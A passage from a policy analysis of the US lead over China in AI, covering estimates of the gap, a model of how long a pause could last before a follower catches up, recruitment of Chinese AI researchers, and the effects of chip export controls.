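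The 11-month figure is so much longer because it measures how long China will need to match the best current American model. Suppose a Chinese model equals the American record, and a day later an American company releases a model that scores ten points more. China is one day behind in the sense that its best score was also the American record a day ago. But Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that speed China would need more than eight months to match the new model. Both ways of measuring the gap are correct, and newspapers usually report the first.

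All these figures are rough. scaling01 had to estimate K3's score from partial results, and the 90% confidence interval covers nearly four months of progress at the frontier. The lead also varies by skill. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes had K3 attack a simulated company network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. The institutes ran only a few tests, but a government worried about cyberattacks should care more about these than about web pages.

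Release dates don't show another part of the lead. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from spring 2026, noted that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out less than two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher. But Anthropic was already using Mythos internally in February, two months before K2.6 appeared, and the post's guess was that this alone made the true gap about six months. Lead here counts from the date a bloc has a capability, whether or not it sells the model. Outsiders rarely know that date, and they may soon see less of China's progress too, since Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

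Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were "at least several months" ahead, and that tougher policy could stretch the lead to 12 to 24 months. The company would gain from such policies, so the larger figure is best read as a target. NDTV reported that the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

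Most of this evidence fits an American lead of four to nine months. The lead may be close to zero in everyday coding, and it could be longer in unreleased systems than anyone outside the companies knows.

### From lead to catch-up time

A country that is six months ahead can probably pause for longer than six months before its rival catches up. The rival can learn from each new model the leader builds, so once the leader stops, the rival gradually runs out of things to copy and has to rely more on its own research.

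Gan turns this into an equation. Each month, the follower advances by $a$ through its own research and closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap $G$ through diffusion. If the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G).$$

Starting from a gap of $G_0$, the solution is

$$G(t) = G_0e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}\left(1 - e^{-\delta t}\right).$$

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, so the catch-up time is

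$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}.$$

Here $u$ is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment when the leader stops. Until then, the follower covers $a + \delta G_0$ a month, so the lead is $L = G_0/(a+\delta G_0)$ months. Dividing one by the other leaves only $u$:

$$\frac{T^*}{L} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

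Gan uses the AI Futures Project's guesses of a four-to-eight-month lead and a catch-up time of about a year. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, and $u$ has to be about 3.9. Diffusion then accounts for $3.9/4.9$, or about 80%, of the follower's progress.

If one unit is a month of the leader's normal progress, the follower starts six units behind and covers one unit a month, 0.2 through its own research and 0.8 through diffusion. After the leader stops, the follower covers 4.1 units in the first six months but needs another six months to cover the last 1.9. By the end, it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

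Gan calculated the 80% from two guesses, so it can't serve as evidence for them. It would therefore be circular to argue that America could safely stop for a year because most Chinese progress is copied, since the year was one of the guesses. The 80% is also sensitive to the assumed lead. If the catch-up time is still 12 months, a lead of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and a lead of eight months implies 58%.

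It is safer to treat the diffusion share as unknown. The table applies Gan's formula to three leads from the range of published estimates.

| Lead | Catch-up time with no diffusion | With 50% diffusion | With 80% diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| 5 months | 5 months | 6.9 months | 10.1 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 months |

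These figures assume that the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. A rival with more compute would catch up sooner. In Gan's fuller simulation without diffusion, a follower that is six months behind and has as much research capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

There is little direct evidence about the share. *America First*, an essay written shortly after K3's release, suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones, but relies on only a few social media posts. scaling01 found that leading Chinese companies' scores had been rising faster than American scores since about autumn 2025, despite China having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could the fact that catching up is easier than leading, or the choice to look at the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

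The benefit of a long pause also depends on what the leader does during it. In Gan's two-country simulation, stopping for 12 months and moving research compute into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If the leader instead gives all its compute to customers during the pause, the chance is 71%, and the follower overtakes the leader. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until it finishes too, even the safety pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

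### Slowing down without stopping

A leader could instead keep going at reduced speed. If it advances by $\nu$ a month, the gap moves towards

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}.$$

A leader therefore stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research speed, $a$. This overtaking threshold is about 20% of full speed in the six-month example and 13% in Gan's fuller simulation, where research gets faster as AI improves.

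A leader that stays above the threshold remains first, but its lead can shrink. The next table shows how long the leader in the example could still pause after a period of moving slowly.

| Leader's speed | Catch-up time after one year | Catch-up time in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | 8.2 months | 6.8 months |
| A quarter | 5.1 months | 1.6 months |
| A tenth | 2.5 months | none: overtaken after 16 months |

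A government that checked only whether its country was ahead would see no problem with developing AI at a quarter of full speed. But if its researchers found a serious fault in their newest model and needed four months to fix it, the follower would catch up in less than two. Slow development and an emergency stop both use up the lead, so a country that wants both has to divide its lead between them.

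### Two ways to widen the margin

Catch-up time also grows if the follower does less research of its own or learns less from the leader. Gan compares three changes, each starting from a catch-up time of 12 months. The last column assumes the leader uses all the extra time for safety research.

| Change | Added catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe after the longest possible pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29% |
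| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 1.3 months | 24% |
| Cut the follower's own research speed by 25% | 1.5 months | 24% |
| Halve diffusion | 2.9 months | 18% |

Gan's formula gives almost the same benefit for equal cuts to the follower's own research and to diffusion, with a 10% cut to either adding about 0.6 months. Stopping leaks looks twice as effective as restricting chips in the table because the table compares a cut of a half with a cut of a quarter. The choice between them should depend on what each would cost and whether anyone could achieve it, which the simulation leaves out.

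Cutting diffusion has the advantage over cutting the follower's own research if the cut is made early. The figures above start from the gap on the day the leader stops, but a cut made years earlier would also change that gap. In the six-month example, if both countries continue for long enough after a 25% cut in diffusion, the lead settles at eight months and the catch-up time at 16 months. After a 25% cut in the follower's own research, the lead settles at only 6.4 months and the catch-up time at 14.2 months. A country that expects to pause in a few years therefore has a good reason to improve security at its AI companies now.

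### Building a lead to spend later

Some people who want a slowdown would first lengthen the American lead. The 2024 proposal to gather frontier development in the United States, so that the US government could slow it down alone, would tighten security at AI companies and admit more foreign researchers. The plan avoids deliberately speeding up American AI because that would defeat its aim. Gathering so much talent in one country might speed it up anyway, a risk acknowledged in the proposal.

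The value of a larger lead depends on how the leader gets it. Suppose America sprints until it is seven months ahead instead of six, and then stops at once. By Gan's formula, with diffusion at 80%, the extra month of lead lengthens the possible pause by about four weeks. But the sprint brings advanced AI a month closer, slightly more than the longer pause delays it, so the world gains no time. The sprint could still be worthwhile if safety researchers learn much more in the time added to the pause than they would have in the month lost to the sprint.

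If America instead returns to its normal speed after the sprint, the extra lead shrinks by about 12% a month, because China has more to copy than before and so moves faster. After a year, about six days of the extra month are left. Even if a pause at that point were certain, the sprint would help only if a month of late delay were worth more than about five months of early delay.

By the same arithmetic, early caution would reduce the American lead by less than it seems. If America stopped for one month today and then returned to full speed, it would recover most of the lost lead within a year, leaving the lead only about six days shorter than it would have been without the pause.

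These results depend on high diffusion. Without diffusion, a month of lead gained or lost early would last until the pause, but a six-month lead would allow a pause of only six months. High diffusion makes a long pause look feasible, but it also makes it hard to build up a lead in advance. Lasting changes, such as better security, avoid this problem because they keep working until the pause. The calculation leaves out any tendency for leads to grow by themselves. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound into better algorithms, and then into a durable lead, as AI does more of the research. If that effect is strong enough, a month gained in an early sprint could grow into more than a month.

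*America First* speculates that America may not need to build anything, because if Chinese companies mostly follow American models, an agreement among American companies to slow down would slow China too. In Gan's model this is partly right, but a follower that does any research of its own still narrows the gap, as the half-speed leader shows. The essay also suggests that companies might release new abilities more slowly while slowing their internal work much less. That would protect the lead very well but do little to reduce total speed, because companies would still have the powerful systems internally almost as soon.

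The plan's largest gap is that America may not use its lead to pause. Anthropic argues that a close race would make companies and governments less careful, but nobody slows down in the more hopeful of its two scenarios for 2028. The American lead is still growing in that scenario, and it also helps democracies deter attacks and bargain with Beijing. Most of those benefits would shrink if America let China catch up, so by the time the lead is long enough for a good pause, many people will have reasons to keep it.

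Uncertainty about the lead gives officials another reason to pause for less time than they expect China to need to catch up. If they plan to stop for a year, but the true lead is five months and half of China's progress is its own, China draws level in the seventh month. A careful government that expected China to need 12 months could stop for nine and keep three in reserve.

A leader is more likely to use its lead to pause if it has settled the terms beforehand. A law could require companies to stop training stronger models once their systems reach a stated level of ability, and let them resume if the lead shrinks to, say, three months. It would have to bind all the American companies, since a company with a domestic rival one month behind can't use the national lead by itself. Letting companies resume would address the most obvious objection, that a pause would let China take the lead.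 But the law would work only if the government could test unreleased American models and make a decent estimate of the ability of unreleased Chinese ones. Even for K3, a model that anyone could use, estimates of the gap ranged from weeks to most of a year.

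## Should AI researchers be drawn away from China?

Recruiting AI researchers from China would lengthen the American lead, but it would probably also bring advanced AI sooner. Better security at American AI companies would lengthen the lead without speeding up AI development.

When a researcher moves to America, like the one admitted in the earlier example, China loses her work to America and she may become more productive. Some of what she learns may then reach China through co-authors or theft, or because she goes back.

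Suppose a group of researchers moves. Let $a$ be the number of months by which they bring America's date forward, $b$ the delay to China from losing them, and $k$ the months China regains from knowledge that flows home. America's date shifts by $-a$ and China's by $b-k$, so the break-even rate is

$$r^{*} = \frac{a}{a+b-k}.$$

As long as China loses more than it regains, this rate is below 1. Anyone who thinks a month of lead is worth at least a month of delay should then welcome the move, no matter how much it speeds up America. The first row of the table repeats the earlier invented example, and the other rows change one effect at a time. All shifts are in months.

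| What happens | America's date | China's date | Lead | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing flows home | −0.5 | +1.5 | +2 | 0.25 |
| The researchers get twice as much done in America | −1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | 0.4 |
| America lacks the chips to employ them well | −0.1 | +1.5 | +1.6 | 0.06 |
| China regains everything it lost | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 1 |
| China regains one and a half times what it lost | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | none: always bad |

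For people who care mostly about America's lead over China, the only possible reason to oppose recruiting researchers from China is that knowledge could flow back there. People who care mostly about delaying AI need to know how much the researchers would speed up American development.

### How many researchers each country has

In the invented numbers, China loses three times as much as America gains, but head counts suggest that the loss and gain are closer to equal. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied authors of papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. They traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. In 2025, 41% of this group worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared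 with 27% and 46% three years earlier.

That makes about 4,200 researchers in China and 3,500 in America. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, and that America would otherwise arrive in month 24 and China in month 33. If 100 of these researchers moved from China to America, America would arrive 0.34 months sooner and China 0.40 months later. The break-even rate would be 0.46.

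A broader count is less favourable to recruitment. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in America, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma. If 1,000 average researchers moved, China would lose 2% of its total and America would gain 7%, so the break-even rate would rise to 0.71. Both counts probably miss many people at American companies that keep their methods secret. If so, each newcomer would speed America up by less, and the break-even rate would be lower.

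Under the formula, the break-even rate is 1 for researchers who move to America from other countries, such as India or France, because China doesn't lose them. Somebody with an $r$ of 0.8 should therefore admit Chinese researchers and turn away Indian ones, unless the Chinese researchers send a lot of knowledge home. American policy does nearly the opposite, since an order from Trump's first term specifically restricts Chinese graduate students. Ma wants the US government to revoke it.

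### The argument for concentrating talent

*Strategic High Skill Immigration*, a 2017 essay later posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that countries such as the United States should make it easier for very skilled people to become citizens. Talented people tend to gather in the same places, so freer movement would put some countries further ahead in AI. With less pressure from competitors, the leading countries could spend more on safety. A single government could also regulate a dangerous technology by law, whereas several would need a treaty.

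The essay argued that competing for engineers is better than an arms race because recruiting one from a rival doesn't increase the total number of engineers. A country that lost enough engineers might be unable to race at all.

The essay also raised the objection that matters most to people who want delay. Researchers who work close together exchange ideas faster, so dangerous technology might arrive before anyone knew how to control it. The essay replied that ideas about safety would spread faster too, and that it was hard to say which effect would be larger. That is a weak answer for someone with a low $r$, who needs safety research to speed up enough to make up for the lost time. The hope that leaders would take more care is also doubtful if an American company's nearest rival is another American company.

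Another objection was that a dictator who took over the country with most of the talent might dominate the world permanently. The essay's reply was that talented people would leave and that other countries could copy what they had missed. That reply is less reassuring if AI does most of the research, because a dictator could then manage without the people who left.

### Spies and co-authors

The essay described espionage as one of the greatest risks of skilled immigration. It cited an estimate that spying had sped up the Soviet nuclear programme by a year, and predicted that spying would help a follower more in AI, because stolen software can be run without building the factories that a stolen bomb design requires. Its author later wrote that, because of espionage, immigration probably reduced other risks more than those from AI, though AI might still account for most of the benefit because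 its dangers were closer.

Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, replies that only a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, and that companies can vet employees and improve security without shutting everyone out. Kraus also thinks China is so close behind that it has little to gain by copying. That seems too optimistic, since a lead of four to nine months leaves several months of progress to steal. A better reason to worry less about spies is that American companies can't yet keep foreign governments out of their computers, so a spy on the staff may add little to what hackers can already get.

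Most knowledge probably flows home legally. *Can we actually "brain-drain" China?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, cites a study by Qingnan Xie and Richard Freeman of scientific papers by Chinese researchers abroad. These papers received about twice as many citations as others of the same age. The researchers often worked with colleagues in China, and papers from China were more likely to cite their work than to cite other foreign work. Xie and Freeman concluded that the diaspora had helped Chinese science catch up between 2000 and 2015.

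The American government could try to stop such exchanges, but the attempt might drive people away. The essay points to the China Initiative, a series of federal prosecutions over ties to China. Only a quarter of the cases involved alleged intent to steal secrets or spy, and 42% of Chinese scientists in one survey said the investigations had affected their plans to stay. The essay instead proposes offering asylum to scientists who resent political control in China. Those scientists would have less reason to help companies that the Chinese government supports, although asylum would probably attract fewer people than ordinary visas do.

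### People who go back

Sheehan and Zhuang's Carnegie study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), found that ten of the 100 leading Chinese researchers in its sample had returned to China within six years. If China gained nothing else from their emigration, it would lose overall unless each returnee was worth at least ten times as much to it as a researcher who had never left. An older Georgetown University study, reported by Waddell for Axios, found that 80% of foreign AI graduates stayed in America. At that rate, each returnee would have to be worth at least five times as much.

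A typical returnee probably isn't worth much to China, but a few may be worth a lot, so a low return rate doesn't prove that China gains little from returnees. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model led some analysts to say that the American lead had shrunk to weeks. More recently, Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

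Qian Xuesen, the most famous returnee to China, did not choose to leave America. He was a rocket scientist who lost his security clearance when officials accused him of being a communist. After five years under house arrest, he went back in 1955 and led China's ballistic missile programme. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* uses his case to argue that excessive suspicion can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

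The essay's remedies for return migration have a similar problem. It suggests keeping foreigners out of the most sensitive work until they change citizenship, but admits this could undermine international cooperation on AI. This restriction would also waste much of their talent, which would suit people who want delay better than people who want a longer lead.

### Does migration add research or only move it?

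The strongest historical evidence that migration adds research comes from Nazi Germany. Caleb Watney reports in The New Atlantis that Nazi dismissals drove out 15% of German physicists, whose papers had received 64% of the citations to German physics. Some of them helped build the American atomic bomb. A 2014 study by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found that after émigré chemists arrived, American inventors filed 31% more patents in the chemists' fields.

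The German scientists had lost their jobs at home, so nearly everything they did in America was a gain for science as a whole. A Chinese AI researcher today can find excellent work in Beijing, so a move from China would probably add less to the world's research than the German scientists' moves did.

The evidence from the Soviet Union is mixed. Ina Ganguli found that Soviet scientists who emigrated caused booms in their fields in America. But George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects as the Soviet newcomers became less productive. They saw no sign that the newcomers had greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced. University posts were scarce, so a job for a Soviet mathematician could mean one fewer for an American.

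*Strategic High Skill Immigration* accepts that the Soviet influx didn't noticeably speed up American science, and treats this as good news. If another influx also didn't speed up American research but slowed the country that the scientists left, America's lead would grow without dangerous technology arriving any sooner. In the formula, $a$ would be zero and recruitment would be good at every positive $r$.

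AI companies are probably less like the mathematics departments of the 1990s than the essay's argument requires. Kraus reports that the companies offer some researchers more than $100 million, which suggests they have plenty of work for additional talented researchers. But if they already have too few chips for their researchers' experiments, newcomers may compete with existing staff for chips, as the mathematicians competed for jobs.

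Studies of American output don't show how much migration adds to world output, because they don't subtract what the migrants would have done at home. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that, in American states from 1940 to 2000, patents per person rose by 9–18% when immigrant graduates' share of the population rose by one percentage point. Some of those inventions might otherwise have appeared in other countries.

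A researcher's move from China to the United States could bring forward the date when advanced AI is first built, even if the world's total research output stayed the same, because that date depends only on the leader's progress. The effect is smaller if she would have published her ideas in China, since Americans could have read them anyway.

### Keeping researchers out

Someone who mainly wants to delay AI could favour the opposite policy and keep researchers out of America. In the online immigration debate mentioned earlier, one writer proposed ending high-skilled immigration programmes. As alternatives, the writer suggested barring people on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, from AI jobs and using federal research money to steer scientists into other fields.

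The writer also argued that people who fear AI but won't support even temporary visa limits must think the danger is fairly small. A critic replied that such people might see no point in risking their reputations for a change that was very unlikely to happen.

Other critics doubted that the limits would slow AI. One cited Britta Glennon's 2023 study of the H-1B programme, which found that American multinationals responded to visa restrictions by hiring more people abroad, particularly in China, India and Canada. A researcher who can't move to California might therefore join the same company's office in Toronto, where she would speed up its work almost as much. If the company hired her in Beijing, its knowledge could spread to Chinese companies more easily, and the limit would shrink America's lead without slowing AI much.

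Deciding which jobs count as AI would also be hard. An immigrant in the debate pointed out that economists run regressions every day, and a visa officer could easily mistake this for machine learning. An economist who got in could still help a technology company earn money to spend on AI. Another participant said that visa problems had forced many valuable safety researchers to leave Berkeley, so a broad limit would slow safety work too.

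One commenter suggested admitting more people who don't work in technology instead. The development economist Lant Pritchett argues that immigration limits encourage companies to automate jobs that foreigners would gladly do. Truck drivers, for example, earn about $23 an hour in America and about $4 in poorer countries, but companies that can't bring in foreign drivers look for machines to do the work. Looser limits would weaken this incentive without drawing AI researchers away from other countries. The effect on frontier AI would probably be small, because the companies building it hope to automate far more than trucking.

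### Sending them to Canada instead

Another way to slow China's AI progress without speeding up America's is for other countries to recruit Chinese AI researchers. The participant who worked on this idea looked for countries with enough of an AI industry to attract researchers, but not so much that the move would defeat the purpose. The countries also had to be hospitable to Chinese immigrants and have visa rules that could realistically be changed. Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore seemed plausible.

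The plan's effect depends on where the recruits would otherwise have worked. The table uses the earlier estimate for 100 leading researchers and assumes that their work in Canada helps neither America nor China.

| Recruits who would otherwise have gone to America | America's date | China's date | Lead | When the plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 | at every $r$ above 0 |
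| Half | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.03 | at every $r$ |
| Four fifths | +0.27 | +0.08 | −0.19 | if $r$ is below 1.4 |
| All | +0.34 | 0 | −0.34 | if $r$ is below 1 |

If Canada recruits only people who would have gone to America, China loses no additional researchers. The plan then slows the leader and shrinks the lead, so it appeals to people with a low $r$, whereas recruitment by America appeals to people with a high $r$. But if less than about 54% of Canada's recruits would otherwise have gone to America, the plan both delays the first arrival and widens the lead.

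Diversion could well exceed that. Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences in 2019. Among those living outside America, 58% thought they had at least a 25% chance of moving there within three years. The figures were 28% for Canada, 25% for Switzerland and 16% for France. Switzerland and France appealed least to people with first degrees from China or America, so those two countries are poor candidates for the plan. But only 21 respondents lived in China, so the survey is weak evidence about the people the plan would most need to attract.

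Better visas alone might not attract them either. In the survey, 91% named professional opportunities as an important reason to move, while just under half named the ease of immigration. A country that created enough good AI jobs to compete with Beijing might become a useful base for American companies, and its recruits would then speed up the leading bloc after all.

### Visas and travel bans in late 2026

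American policy has made moving to the United States harder, though for reasons that have little to do with AI. In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging employers $103,265 for most new H-1B visas. Universities and certain nonprofit and government research organisations wouldn't have to pay. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that courts had struck down an earlier $100,000 charge.

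The fee would hardly matter to a company that pays a researcher $100 million, but it could stop a start-up from hiring a junior engineer. The Economic Innovation Group's He and Eckhardt estimate that nearly 1,000 people who received H-1B visas in 2024 worked in AI, not counting university researchers. The United States has between 50,000 and 200,000 AI jobs, so even ending these visas entirely would reduce the AI workforce by at most about 2% a year. He and Eckhardt also calculate that choosing applicants by wage instead of by lottery would have more than tripled the number of AI workers receiving visas, to 3,330.

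Rules for students may have a larger effect in the long run. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed limiting student stays to four years unless the government granted an extension. Doctorates usually take longer. Kraus cites a survey of foreign students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay, in which 18% said they definitely would not have come under such a rule and another 31% said they probably wouldn't have.

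Many researchers whom America might once have attracted now never leave China. In 2025, 69% of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, which finds that China now produces frontier researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad. Easier American visas may therefore attract fewer people than they would have a decade ago.

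China is recruiting too, with a new visa for scientists and large research grants, but it has had little success attracting foreigners so far. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in America in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

The Chinese government has also made it harder to leave China. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 ban foreign travel by citizens whom officials consider a potential threat to technology security, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, a Slovenian report, says that start-up founders and leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need Beijing's permission even for short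 private trips. Their spouses and children now need it too.

*Strategic High Skill Immigration* had predicted that easier immigration to democracies might lead authoritarian governments to restrict departures. It also expected such restrictions to deter newcomers, who wouldn't want to be trapped. The travel rules may thus help China keep its best people while making Chinese researchers in America less willing to return. They also limit the personal contact through which people pass on skills that are hard to write down. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a researcher named Li who thinks this "tacit layer" is what stops moving when borders tighten.

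### How much will researchers matter?

DeepSeek produced strong models with relatively little computing power, and Kraus credits its talented staff for this. If clever researchers can make up for missing chips, China loses a lot when one of them leaves, and the break-even rate is low.

But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If America has ten times China's compute, as one earlier estimate suggests, and the broad head count is right, the average American AI researcher has about 36 times as much compute as the average Chinese one. A researcher who moved might get far more done, while her former colleagues could use the chips she left behind. America would then gain much more than China lost, and the rate would be close to 1.

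The total number of researchers will matter less as AI does more of the research. If speed rises with the square root of their number, 10% more researchers would make a milestone 24 months away arrive about 1.1 months sooner, but if it rises only with the tenth root, the gain would be about a week. China's loss would shrink in the same way, so the break-even rate would hardly change, but the decision would matter much less for AI. Gan's model of the later stages of AI development includes no human researchers.

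The effect of drawing researchers away also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. A student who starts a doctorate in America in late 2026 will probably finish after 2030. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, student visas issued now will barely affect when either country gets there. Moves by people who already know how the newest models work could still matter, because one of them could carry months of unpublished progress to a rival in an afternoon. Someone who expects advanced AI that soon therefore has more reason to worry about which researchers leave America than about how many it admits.

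## Do chip export controls slow AI overall or only widen the gap?

AI companies need both chips and researchers, but chips are much easier for governments to count and to stop at a border. The Council on Foreign Relations describes American policy since 2022 as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China. The United States has pursued this mainly by limiting China's access to advanced chips.

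Export controls leave China with less compute, so it reaches any given level of AI later. Their effect on when any country first reaches that level depends on what happens to the chips China doesn't get. If factories make chips for American companies instead, America speeds up. If nobody else wants the chips, their maker loses money, and America may even slow down a little.

### What the United States restricts

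American export rules cover AI chips, the machines that make them and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. China has no access to the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits. It can still get some older machines and have them serviced, and Anthropic wants the US government to stop both.

The Commerce Department relaxed its chip rules in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review proposed sales to China case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a 2024 model. They previously refused such sales in most cases. The seller must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. For each chip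 model, the seller can ship China at most half as many as it has shipped to American customers. Officials still normally refuse sales of more powerful chips.

Chinese companies have also obtained chips through their foreign offices. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever its offices are. The requirement dates from 2023, but the Trump administration left a gap for about a year. An industry source told The Jakarta Post (2026) that hundreds of thousands of chips might have gone through it.

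Renting chips abroad was also legal, because export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January to change this, but the Senate hadn't passed the bill by May. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, does much the same by regulation. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the buyer is an American company and the supplier meets reporting requirements.

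Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance. The January rule's limit for a single chip is 21,000 units, so a data centre crosses the threshold with about 570 chips at that limit. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

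### What China has bought

Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved about 879,000. These figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a release of records that the government normally keeps secret. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

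Most of those chips may never have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) says the records, dated 11 May, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At a reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, hadn't approved large imports.

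In late 2026, the Chinese government was doing more than the American one to keep H200s out of China. A new American ban would barely change either country's AI timeline unless Beijing eased its own restrictions.

### How much compute is at stake

China can't yet make up for missing imports with its own chips. CFR estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produced about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and that this will fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. CFR generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. For Huawei's share to fall that far while its output grows fivefold, Nvidia's total computing power must grow roughly twelvefold over those two years. If Nvidia grows more slowly, Huawei's share will fall less.

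The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared how much AI computing power America and China could add in 2026. It expected America to add 21 to 49 times as much as China if no American chips were exported or smuggled to China. The higher figure counts the speed of the newest American chips when they calculate with very low-precision numbers.

The first and last rows of this table are IFP's estimates. The middle rows combine them with IFP's later estimate that a million H200s would give China four times as much computing power as its own factories could make in 2026.

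| Chips that reach China in 2026 | American advantage in new compute |
|---|---|
| None | 21 to 49 times |
| 89,000, about what Nvidia sold in the quarter to October | 15 to 36 times |
| All 879,000 approved chips | 5 to 11 times |
| As many H200s as China wants | 1.2 to 6.7 times |

The number of chips sold matters far more than whether America allows any sales. When Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment argued that selling millions could upend the competition, but that selling a small number slowly would have much less effect. Selling newer chips would have a larger effect. IFP estimated that selling China the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's next generation, would cut a 31-fold American advantage to less than fourfold, and in the most extreme case put China slightly ahead.

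Anthropic cites a study in which America has about 11 times China's compute if it tightens the controls. That ratio is lower than the 25-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei, probably because it compares the compute each country can use rather than one year's output from two companies.

Smuggling makes all these ratios uncertain. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, slightly more than Nvidia's legal sales in the October quarter. Anthropic also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained theirs in Southeast Asian data centres. The estimate of a 21-to-49-fold advantage assumes no smuggling, so it overstates what controls have achieved.

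### When controls bring advanced AI sooner

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, and in 2026 it couldn't make enough of them. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that demand for one of TSMC's most advanced production processes was three times what it could supply. All three big makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had also sold out for the year. Under those conditions, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip that uses the same memory. B200s are so much faster that America would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), TechInsights also expected Chinese orders to compete directly with those of existing customers.

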